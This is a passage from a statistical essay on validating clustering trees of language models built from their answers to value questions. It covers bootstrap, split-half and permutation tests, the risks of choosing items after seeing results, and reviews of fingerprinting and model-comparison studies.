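ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

Moving one of six models to another group lowers the index from 1 to 0.32, so a low score in a small sample may mean very little. The index can also fall below 0. In the four-model example, the groupings by size and by developer have no pair in common, and their ARI is −0.5.

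The cophenetic correlation, which the biologists Robert Sokal and James Rohlf introduced in 1962, is the correlation between the distances in the original table and the heights at which the same pairs of models join in the tree. It doesn't require cutting the tree. For the original ten items in the four-model example, it is 0.76.

| Pair | In common | Distance | Height in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
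| A1–B1 and A2–B2 | size | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A1–A2 and B1–B2 | developer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A1–B2 and A2–B1 | neither | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The set with four size items and six developer items also has a cophenetic correlation of 0.76, although its tree groups the models by developer. A high cophenetic correlation means that a tree represents the distances between models well, but it is no reason to trust the questions used to calculate those distances.

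Some researchers correlate two tables of distances directly, without building trees. For these two question sets, the correlation is 0.79 because both tables put the pairs with nothing in common farthest apart, yet the groups are completely different. Wu and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.78, between two unrelated sets of prompts, so that figure alone doesn't show that both sets would produce the same groups.

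### Repeat runs

The simplest test is to ask every model the same questions again and treat each run as a separate model when building the tree. If either run of a model is grouped with a different model before it is grouped with the other run, the tree can't separate those two models.

The second run should change details that ought not to affect the answers. Khan and colleagues put questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its label. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of countries' average answers.

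Repeating questions gives more accurate distances for those questions only. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, worked out how large the remaining error can be when researchers turn written replies into lists of numbers and compare models by their average lists. With high probability, the error in the table used to map the models is at most

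C × n / √(m × r) + Γ / r

where n is the number of models, m the number of questions and r the number of replies to each question. Γ is an upper limit on how much a model's replies to one question vary, and C is a constant that depends on the replies. Going from 10 replies per question to 40 halves the first term and quarters the second. The error here is the gap between the measured table and the one that unlimited replies to the same m questions would give. Other questions don't enter into it.

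### Redrawing the items

In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a way to test the groups in a tree of species. A program draws 100 traits at random with replacement from a table of, say, 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It builds a tree from the new table, repeats both steps many times, and counts how often each group appears. For language models, the questions take the place of the traits.

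In the four-model example, the number of size items varies between redraws of the ten items. The tree groups the models by size if more than five are size items and by developer if fewer than five are. Over many redraws, the size groups appear in 63% of trees and the developer groups in 17%, and the other 20% are ties. With 60 size items and 40 developer items, the size groups appear in about 97% of trees. The proportions are the same, so the increase comes entirely from having more items.

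The number of items matters because a distance is an estimate. If two models would disagree on a share d of a large pool of yes/no items, the standard error of their distance on n independent items is

√(d × (1 − d) / n)

For a distance of 0.3, this gives an error of about 0.14 with 10 items, as before. With 75 items the error is about 0.05, so a measured distance of 0.3 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.4.

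A tree depends on which of two distances is smaller, and small gaps take many more items to establish. Suppose A is 0.30 from B and 0.35 from C, and B and C are 0.30 apart. Only the items on which B and C disagree can make one of them closer to A, so the standard error of the gap is

√((0.30 − 0.05²) / n)

With 75 items, the standard error is 0.063, larger than the gap of 0.05. About 480 items are needed to make the standard error half the size of the gap. Many of the lower branches in published trees may depend on gaps of this size.

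Both these formulas and Felsenstein's method assume independent items. Suppose the 100 items are ten questions, each asked in ten wordings, and each model gives the same answer to every wording of a question. Redrawing single items still puts the size groups in about 97% of trees, as if all 100 items were independent. The researcher should instead redraw all ten wordings of a question together, as a block. The size groups then appear in 63% of trees, the same as for ten items.

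If a profile averages the items for each value, the researcher should redraw items separately within each value. The PVQ-40 has only three hedonism items, and about 4% of plain redraws of its 40 items would contain none of them.

In 2006, Ryota Suzuki and Hidetoshi Shimodaira published pvclust, a general program for measuring how strongly data support each group in a clustering. It redraws samples of several sizes, by default from half to 1.4 times the original number of items, and records how the frequency of each group changes with sample size. It uses this trend to calculate a corrected level of support, because the plain frequency is biased. The program redraws items one at a time, so a researcher whose set includes paraphrases should average them first.

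Neither method can correct a biased choice of items. If someone kept only the items on which different developers' models answer differently, every redraw will also contain only such items.

### Split halves

A researcher can also divide the items at random into two halves, build a tree from each and compare the trees. Unlike two bootstrap samples, the halves share no items. When the ten items of the four-model example are split into two sets of five, both halves group the models by size only 48% of the time. With 60 size items and 40 developer items, both halves do so about 93% of the time.

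Each half is shorter than the full set, so the test is somewhat too strict. For correlations between tables of distances, a standard correction estimates how well two full-length sets would agree:

full-length correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

If the tables from the two halves correlate at 0.6, the estimate is 0.75. As with the bootstrap, all the wordings of a question have to stay in the same half, or the tables will correlate partly because both halves contain the same question.

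Yax and colleagues ran a version of this test on *PhyloLM*. Geneticists compare two populations by how common each variant of a gene is in both. In *PhyloLM*, a prompt plays the part of the gene, and the first four characters that a model writes in reply play the part of the variant. The similarity of two models is

similarity = Σ(p × q) / √(Σp² × Σq²)

Here p and q are the shares of the two models' replies that begin with a given string, and the sums run over all strings and all prompts. The distance is −log(similarity). If one model continues a prompt with "vote" 70% of the time and "list" 30%, and another uses each 50% of the time, their similarity on that prompt is 0.5 / √(0.58 × 0.5), or about 0.93.

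Prompts are useful for grouping models only if they are neither too easy nor too open. Every model would complete "May the force be with" the same way, so that prompt can't separate them. If prompts were so open that no two models ever began a reply alike, all the models would be equally far apart. Yax and colleagues took lines from collections of mathematical web pages and computer code and cut each one off at a random point between the 20th and 100th character.

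To choose the number of prompts and replies, Yax and colleagues made eight separate sets of prompts at each size, from 16 to 256 prompts, and compared the eight resulting tables of similarities. Larger sets made the tables agree better, while the number of replies to each prompt had almost no effect on this agreement. But with too few replies, even identical models can look different. If two identical models each have ten equally likely continuations, they match only 10% of the time with one reply each. Yax and colleagues therefore also compared the tables with a much more precise one, based on 2,048 prompts and 128 replies to each. They settled on 128 prompts with 32 replies to each, or 4,096 queries for each model.

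A researcher can't use this result to decide how many value questions to ask. To save money, Yax and colleagues ran the test on only five small OpenAI models, all versions of ada and babbage, which give ten pairwise distances. None of the prompts concerned values, and in each comparison all eight sets came from a single source, either the mathematical pages or the code.

### What a larger question set converges on

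Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues proved a more general result of the same kind in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024). Their method turns replies into lists of numbers, as in the Llama 2 experiment by Helm and colleagues, and places each model on a map according to its average replies. The measured map approaches a fixed "true" map as the number of replies per question grows. This still holds if the number of questions grows as well, provided that the replies don't vary too much and the distances between models approach fixed values as questions are added.

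The true map in the theorem depends on the questions, as Acharyya and colleagues say. If the questions are drawn at random from a pool, a larger sample gives distances closer to those for the whole pool, whatever its mix of items. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that enough questions reveal how similar the models really are.

In their experiment, they made up to 50 versions of a Llama 3 model, each with its own sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher placed before every question. One sentence praised his work on the design of experiments, and another criticised his views on eugenics. They asked these versions up to 174 questions about Fisher, 50 times each. Maps made from samples of the questions came closer to the full map as the samples grew, and adding questions seemed to help more than adding replies to the same questions.

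That advice is useful for anyone with a fixed budget, though the best balance depends on how much the replies vary. But the measured maps were judged against the map from all 174 questions, which were all about Fisher. If the questions had been about cooking, the 50 versions would probably have looked almost identical, and the measured maps would have converged on a map showing almost no differences.

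Acharyya and colleagues mention that models can be compared without any questions, by comparing their internal weights. They expect some question sets to approximate this comparison better than others. This may not help much in grouping models by their values, since two models with very different weights can give the same advice.

### Leaving out one theme

A bootstrap can give strong support to a group that depends on one theme. Suppose the four models answer 20 items on each of five themes. On each of the first four themes, five items split the models by size, four split them by developer, and the models agree on the other eleven. On the fifth theme, all 20 items split them by developer.

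| | Items that split by size | Items that split by developer | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five themes | 20 | 36 | developer |
| Without one of the four mixed themes | 15 | 32 | developer |
| Without the fifth theme | 20 | 16 | size |

If the researcher redraws single items, about 98% of the trees group the models by developer. If the researcher leaves out the fifth theme, the models group by size instead. Redrawing whole themes also shows that the grouping by developer depends on the fifth theme, because about a third of the redraws omit that theme (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and all of those trees group the models by size.

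A group that disappears when questions on one theme are removed may still be real. Kirgis found that OpenAI's models stood apart mainly on vignettes about loyalty. Rebuilding the grouping without those vignettes would show whether the models share a general outlook or only a lenient view of disloyalty. Either result would be worth reporting, but the group would need to be described differently in each case.

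Khan and colleagues tested whether a few themes can stand in for the rest. They used a survey of 24 questions that scores countries on six cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. They divided the countries (the paper gives both 65 and 75) among five language models and had each model answer as people from its assigned countries would. They then grouped the countries using one dimension, then two, and so on up to five. The withheld dimensions at each step were those not yet added, rather than a fixed set reserved for testing.

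The adjusted Rand index was close to what random grouping would give when few dimensions were used, and rose above 0.8 when more were added. The same happened with real people's answers, so language models aren't alone in having values that a few dimensions fail to predict. Among the dimensions, indulgence did most to reproduce the expected groups of countries, and masculinity did most to disrupt them.

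The high scores may be weaker evidence of stable groups than they look. If the reference grouping used all six dimensions, as the design suggests, a grouping based on five of them shares most of its data with the reference and would agree with it even if the dimensions were unrelated. A stricter test would group the models by three dimensions, then by the other three, and compare the results.

The experiment also grouped countries as the models portrayed them, and each model portrayed different countries, so it doesn't directly estimate how stable a tree of models would be. To adapt it, a researcher could group the models by their answers on half the themes, then check whether their answers on the other half give the same groups.

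### A second instrument

The most demanding test is to replace every question. Didenko and colleagues ran 48 versions of their analysis for GYROval, but this doesn't serve the same purpose because none of the versions added new scenarios.

*PhyloLM* provides a mild test of this kind by switching its prompts from mathematics to code. Yax and colleagues compared the full trees as well as the Mistral descendants. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear families with both kinds of prompt. GPT-3, OPT and some Falcon models mixed with one another in both trees, though they were somewhat further apart with code. This is good evidence that the families don't depend on mathematical text. But descent affects almost everything a model writes, and there is less reason to expect a shared attitude to authority or risk to show up in every subject.

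A more recent study, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), found that some groups do depend on the text used to compare the models. It mapped 552 open models by calculating the probability each model assigned to each reply in a collection of ready-made prompt-reply pairs. The distance between two models approximates how much their replies would differ, averaged over the prompts in the collection, so a different collection gives a different average.

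They first kept the original prompts but added "Let's think step by step", wrote the prompt twice, or did both. The models moved across the map in a regular way, and the sum of the two separate shifts predicted the combined shift with a median error of about 6%. As with questionnaire scores, a shift that all the models share would leave the groups unchanged.

Oyama and colleagues also compared maps from two collections of training material, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. They based each map on how much more probable a reply became when the model was given the prompt. Models trained on one collection tended to lie close together on that collection's map and to scatter on the other. After SmolLM2, a small model, was trained on Tulu 3, this measure rose from 78 to 112 on Tulu 3 text and fell slightly, from 50 to 47, on Infinity-Instruct.

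The researchers judged the groups by eye on two-dimensional maps, which they warn distort distances. The pattern still suggests a risk for trees that group models by their values. If a question set resembles one company's training material, that company's models may form a group that doesn't appear with questions from another source.

Few studies have given several instruments to pairs of models from the same company. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) did so for another purpose in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They repeated four experiments in which political scientists had tested whether people judge policies by the arguments or by party loyalty. The policies included an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and a tax cut. Across 73 conditions, the experiments varied details such as which party supported the policy and whether people would have to justify their opinions.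 The researchers tested ten models, two each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, with one reasoning model in each pair.

They report that only the Mistral models behaved alike in every study where both had given enough answers. Many models changed their support for the energy law in much the same way, but in the experiment on oil drilling and immigration, no two models' changes in support were related. A tree built from one experiment would probably not match a tree built from the other.

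The exception for Mistral, whose models were described as consistent "across studies", may rest on a single study. Pate and colleagues left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. Judging by the results they list, both Mistral models had enough answers only in the energy study. OpenAI's was the only pair with enough answers in all four studies, so it had far more chances to differ. The two Anthropic models could not be compared in any study because Claude 4.5 Haiku left too many questions unanswered. Most of the pairs also combined an older model with a newer one, so a difference within a company could come from the model's age or its reasoning.

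When two instruments give the same groups, the match is stronger evidence if there are more models. Four models can form two groups of two in only three ways, so two unrelated instruments that both split them evenly will match a third of the time. The chance of a match falls to 10% for six models in two groups of three, and to about 3% for eight models in two groups of four. Barmettler had eight models that answered both the Swiss survey and the referendum questions, which is just enough to make a perfect match convincing but too few to conclude much from a partial one.

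## How a question set can produce the expected family tree

A researcher who expects models from the same company to group together can produce a family tree that shows this, even if the models' answers contain no groups. This can happen if the researcher chooses questions from a large pool in a way that depends, even indirectly, on how the tree turns out.

### A perfect tree from random answers

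Suppose two models from developer A and two from developer B each answer 1,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin, so sharing a developer has no effect on their answers. For each question, the four answers can form 16 equally likely patterns. In two of these patterns, A's models give one answer and B's models give the other, so about 125 of the 1,000 questions split the models exactly by developer.

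If the researcher keeps only those 125 items, the distance is 0 between models from the same developer and 1 between models from different developers. The item bootstrap gives both developer groups 100% support and split halves give the same tree, because both checks use only the selected items. On 1,000 new items, all six distances return to about 0.5.

The tree built from the selected items would look the same if each developer's models really did have a lot in common, so the useful evidence is the number of items that passed. By chance, about 125 items will split the models by developer, and about 125 will split them into each of the two other possible pairings. If 200 items split them by developer and 125 into each of the other pairings, the excess would be hard to explain by luck. Readers can make this comparison only if the researcher publishes the whole pool.

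Less drastic rules also produce the expected family tree. Suppose the researcher believes that models from one company should agree, and treats any item on which they disagree as "noisy". The table shows how this rule affects the same random answers.

| Rule | Items kept | Distance, same developer | Distance, different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop items on which both developers' pairs disagree | 750 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
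| Drop items on which either developer's pair disagrees | 250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Keep only exact splits by developer | 125 | 0 | 1.00 |

Dropping a quarter of the items is enough to create two developer groups. With 750 items, chance would typically move each distance by only about 0.02, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.50 would look very reliable.

### Choices made after seeing the tree

A researcher can bias a question set towards the expected family tree without meaning to. If they write the questions in small batches, draw a tree from each batch, and rewrite the batches whose trees look wrong, the finished set will lean towards the expected groups. This can feel like quality control, because a tree that scatters a company's models seems to show that the questions are bad.

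Choosing themes can have a similar effect, though here the group may reflect a real difference. Kirgis found that OpenAI's models judged disloyalty leniently. A researcher who knows this and fills a questionnaire with loyalty items will probably find an OpenAI group, and will probably find it again with new loyalty items. The group may disappear only when the new items cover the full range of subjects the researcher claims to have studied. Researchers should therefore draw held-out items from the original pool before narrowing it to a few themes.

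Other choices can also produce the expected tree while the items stay fixed. Suppose six models, three from each of two developers, give answers that contain no real groups, and every analysis divides the models into two groups of three. Each analysis then has a one in ten chance of matching the developers. If the researcher can choose among three refusal codings, two distance measures and three rules for dropping items, there are 18 possible trees. If these were independent, at least one would match the developers 85% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They all use the same answers, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 10%. The researcher can benefit from this without drawing all 18 trees, by stopping at the first one that looks right.

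Writing down the choices in advance prevents most of this. When that is no longer possible, the researcher can publish the trees from all 18 analyses, including the ones that don't show the expected groups.

### Choosing prompts to tell models apart

In fingerprinting, researchers can legitimately choose prompts that separate models, because the aim is to identify a model from its own characteristics, for example to check whether an online service is running the model it advertises. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish fingerprinting from watermarking, in which someone deliberately adds a signal. They also point out that any identification method has to control both false matches and missed matches.

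Researchers who only want to identify models by their answers can select the prompts that do this best, as long as they test those prompts on new answers. Parikh's search for questions that identify 94 models had this aim. A tree of values is meant to show that some models share an outlook, and prompts selected to produce the groups can't support that conclusion.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which model had answered a prompt that the classifier had not seen in training. The study collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different model family. The researchers divided the prompts into five parts, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same part, then trained the classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth. It named the right model 81% of the time, compared with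 12.5% for guessing. After a language model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifier was still right 56% of the time.

Modarres and colleagues centred the embeddings by subtracting the eight models' average embedding for a prompt from the embedding of each answer. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 66% to 84% on prompts it had not seen, which supports centring as a way to find small differences. But those differences could be in style rather than values, since embeddings can reflect both.

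They also held out whole sources of prompts. The fingerprints mostly carried over to the new sources, but accuracy fell sharply on tasks that tightly constrained the answer. Yes/no questionnaires leave a model very little room for style, so they may produce different groups than free writing does.

A classifier can also separate closely related models. The classifier that combined all the types of evidence was right 61% to 72% of the time on pairs of Llama models, compared with 50% for guessing. A fingerprint that distinguishes every model from every other gives no reason to group models by company.

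### When a model is not among the known ones

Held-out models are a harder test than held-out prompts. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) put 20 ordinary instructions to 115 open models, four times each, and compared the answers with reference answers collected earlier. The closest reference came from the correct model 81% of the time. Every model tested was among the references, so a correct match was always available.

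In another experiment, Hu and colleagues left some models out of the references to test whether the program could identify them as unknown. They set a limit on the distance to the nearest reference, intended to accept 95% of the tests of known models. The same limit accepted 83.5% of the tests of unknown models. A trained filter that used more than the smallest distance reduced this to 52%. A stricter filter accepted only 18% of the tests of unknown models but also rejected 15.5% of the tests of known models.

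A tree must place every model next to another, however different they are. If a new model from an unfamiliar company lands on the Claude branch, the other branches may simply be farther away. The height of the join shows how different the model is from that branch, and is worth checking before anyone attributes the placement to shared training.

The same approach can test a selected question set. Suppose the researcher keeps the 125 items that happened to split A1 and A2 from B1 and B2, then puts them to A3, a third model from developer A. If the items reflect something about the developer, A3 should be much closer to A1 and A2 than to B1 and B2. If the answers are random, A3 will be about 0.5 from each of the four models, with a standard error of about 0.045. It would still have a roughly even chance of being slightly closer to A's models than to B's, so the researcher has to check the distances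 as well as which branch A3 joins.

Hu and colleagues also found that changing a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, can shift its output as much as switching to another model in the same family. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average separation was 0.975 when a model's temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.8, and 0.943 between two different models from the same family. If a researcher ran one company's models at one temperature and another company's at a different one, the settings alone might make the models group by company. These figures come from free text, and the effect on a yes/no questionnaire could be much smaller.

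### Trees checked against records of descent

Developers often document which model they started from, which gives researchers tracing descent an advantage over those studying values. Wu and colleagues drew their prompts at random, so the groups in their large tree can't come from choosing prompts to fit the expected tree.

Wu and colleagues also used held-out data in their test of documented relationships, training the classifier on 80% of the pairs and testing it on the rest, for each of five splits. This is a good precaution, but it is weaker than holding out models, because a popular base model can appear in training with one descendant and in testing with another.

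About one in ten of the pairs classified as related had no documented relationship. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these pairs may have unrecorded relationships. Some records are incomplete. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2, for example, describe these models as fine-tuned from Llama without naming the version, and the map placed one among the base Llama models and the other among the chat versions. But if agreement with the records counts as a success and disagreement counts as a discovery, no result could count against the method. A suspected relationship needs confirmation from the developer or from the models' weights.

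Branch lengths need the same caution, because a long branch can come from very little training. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, ten examples moved it by 0.69 and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80. Branch length is therefore a poor measure of how much work or time separates two models, though Wu and colleagues interpret the longer branches for Qwen and Gemma as a sign that these families evolved faster than Llama.

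Hu and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier project, say that claims about shared ancestry, copied weights or common training data need evidence beyond similar responses. They recommend documentation or a comparison of the models' parameters, and a way for the accused developer to contest the claim. Their mathematics has the same limit. Even if two models' encoded replies had identical distributions for almost every possible prompt, this would not settle how the models were trained.

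There is usually no reliable record of which models share the same values, so researchers tend to check their groupings against the developers' names. This check is circular if those names also influenced the choice of questions.

### Shuffling the developers' names

A permutation test measures how often a result at least as strong as the real one would appear if the developers' names were unrelated to the answers. The researcher keeps the answers fixed, reassigns the names to the models in every possible way, and calculates the same statistic each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give a result at least as strong as the real one.

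The result depends on when the researcher shuffles the names. Suppose eight models, two from each of four developers, answer 1,000 yes/no items at random, and the researcher drops every item on which any developer's two models disagree. Each pair agrees on about half the items, so all four pairs agree on about one in 16 (0.5⁴), which leaves about 63 items. On those items, the distance is 0 between models from the same developer and about 0.5 between models from different developers.

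There are 105 ways to divide eight models into four pairs. If the researcher shuffles the names but keeps the same 63 items, only the real pairing gives all four pairs a distance of 0. The p-value is therefore 1/105, or just under 0.01, even though the group doesn't exist.

The correct test repeats the selection for every shuffle, applying the same rule to the new pairs and all 1,000 items. Each of the 105 ways to pair the models then gets its own set of about 63 items on which its pairs always agree. The distance within pairs is 0 for every pairing, so the real pairing has no smaller a distance than any other and the p-value is 1.

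This works only if the selection follows a rule that a program can repeat. If a researcher changed the items because a pilot tree "looked wrong", nobody can repeat that judgment 105 times, and the only sound test is a new set of items. If the selection never used the developers' names, as with screening by item discrimination, the researcher can select the items once and shuffle the names afterwards.

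### Too few models for a small p-value

The number of models also limits what the test can show. Six models can be divided into three pairs in 5 × 3 = 15 ways, because the first model can have any of five partners and the next unpaired model any of three, which leaves one pair. The real pairing always counts as doing at least as well as itself, so the p-value can't fall below 1/15, or about 0.067.

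| Models | Groups | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | two pairs | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | two groups of three | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | three pairs | 15 | 0.067 |
| 8 | two groups of four | 35 | 0.029 |
| 8 | four pairs | 105 | 0.0095 |
| 9 | three groups of three | 280 | 0.0036 |

Running 10,000 random shuffles doesn't help with six models, because the shuffles just repeat the same 15 divisions. A sample with one model from each company allows no test, since every shuffle gives the same groups.

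Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, met this limit with six directions in a model's internal activity, one for each of the moral foundations care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Moral psychologists expect the first three to form one group and the last three another. There are only 10 distinct ways to split six directions into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the expected groups and acknowledges that the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 level. The clustering most consistently paired care with sanctity, which were expected to fall in different groups.

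A study of six models can't establish developer groups by shuffling developer names. With two groups of three, the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.10, so a result of 0.10 doesn't show that the groups are absent.

Even a small p-value shows only that the names are associated with the answers. If one company's models in the sample are all large and another's are all small, differences caused by size will look like differences between companies. The researcher can control for size by shuffling names only among models of similar size, but this leaves fewer possible divisions. In the four-model example it leaves two, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. The test will also find developer groups if each company's pair is two versions of almost the same model, but that wouldn't show that companies have a consistent outlook across their products.

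### One company's models can carry the result

A study may find that models group by company when only one company's models do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives figures for each company that show this. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games from economics, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

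To see whether models from one company reason alike, Affonso took the text that models wrote while deciding, converted it into numbers based on word frequencies, and calculated silhouette scores. The silhouette of a model is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if a model is much nearer its own group, 0 if the two distances are equal, and negative if another group is nearer.

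In the four-model example with six size items and four developer items, A1 is 0.4 from B1, 0.6 from A2 and 1.0 from B2. For the grouping by size, a is 0.4 and b is 0.8, which gives a silhouette of 0.5. For the grouping by developer, a is 0.6 and b is 0.7, which gives 0.14. Both scores are positive, but the tree shows only the size groups, so a slightly positive silhouette doesn't mean that a tree will show the group.

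Anthropic's six models had silhouette scores between 0.20 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.48. OpenAI's models all had negative scores, with a mean of −0.60. An OpenAI model with that score would be, on average, 2.5 times as far from OpenAI's other models as from the nearest other company's models. Across all the companies, the score was 0.001.

Another measure in the same study shows grouping by company, but only because of Anthropic's models. The average distance between models from different companies was 1.33 times the average distance between models from the same company, and this ratio fell to 1.0 when Affonso removed Anthropic. Among the remaining companies, models from the same company were on average no closer to one another than to other companies' models. The average-linkage tree shows the same pattern, with Anthropic's models in a tight cluster and OpenAI's spread across the branches.

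These scores describe how the models write, and Anthropic's models used words such as "fairness" two to three times as often as others. Four of its six models were also among the nine that played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 models also played one another. Since the opponent's moves affect what a model writes, playing only fixed strategies may have made Anthropic's models look more alike. It probably doesn't explain the whole cluster, because Anthropic's two smaller models also played other models and still had positive scores.

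The models' choices support part of the result. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, and its two smaller ones 39% to 40%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, but the OpenAI and Google ranges are so wide that it is hard to predict how often one of their models will cooperate from its developer alone.

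Which models are listed can therefore determine whether a tree groups them by developer. The table gives two possible lists, each with two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models.

| List | Anthropic | OpenAI | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Claude models, small GPT-5 models | any two from 69.0% to 71.5% | GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | same developer |
| Mixed | Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 39–40% | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini |

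A tree built from cooperation rates would separate the companies perfectly for the first list. For the mixed list, it would join Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini, then add GPT-4o Mini and finally Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of games also matters. All 25 models behaved much alike in competitive games such as auctions, with no systematic difference between companies, so a researcher who dropped the cooperation games might find no Anthropic group in the models' choices.

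Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on written principles explains the tight cluster, but concedes that the data can't establish the cause. Only one company forms a clear group, so anything else peculiar to that company is an equally possible explanation. Reporting a score for each developer and repeating the analysis without each one in turn at least shows which companies the finding applies to.

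### A checklist for readers

- Did the researchers publish every item they tried, with the answers and a reason for each exclusion?
- Did they choose the items without using the developers' names?
- Did they fix the refusal coding, the distance measure and the list of models before they drew a tree?
- Do the groups reappear with items from the original pool, and with models, that played no part in the selection?
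- If the names did influence the selection, did the researchers repeat it for every shuffle?
- Do the models allow at least 20 different divisions, so that a p-value of 0.05 is possible?
- Do the groups remain when any one developer is left out?
- If the researchers claim shared training or descent, what evidence do they have besides similar answers?
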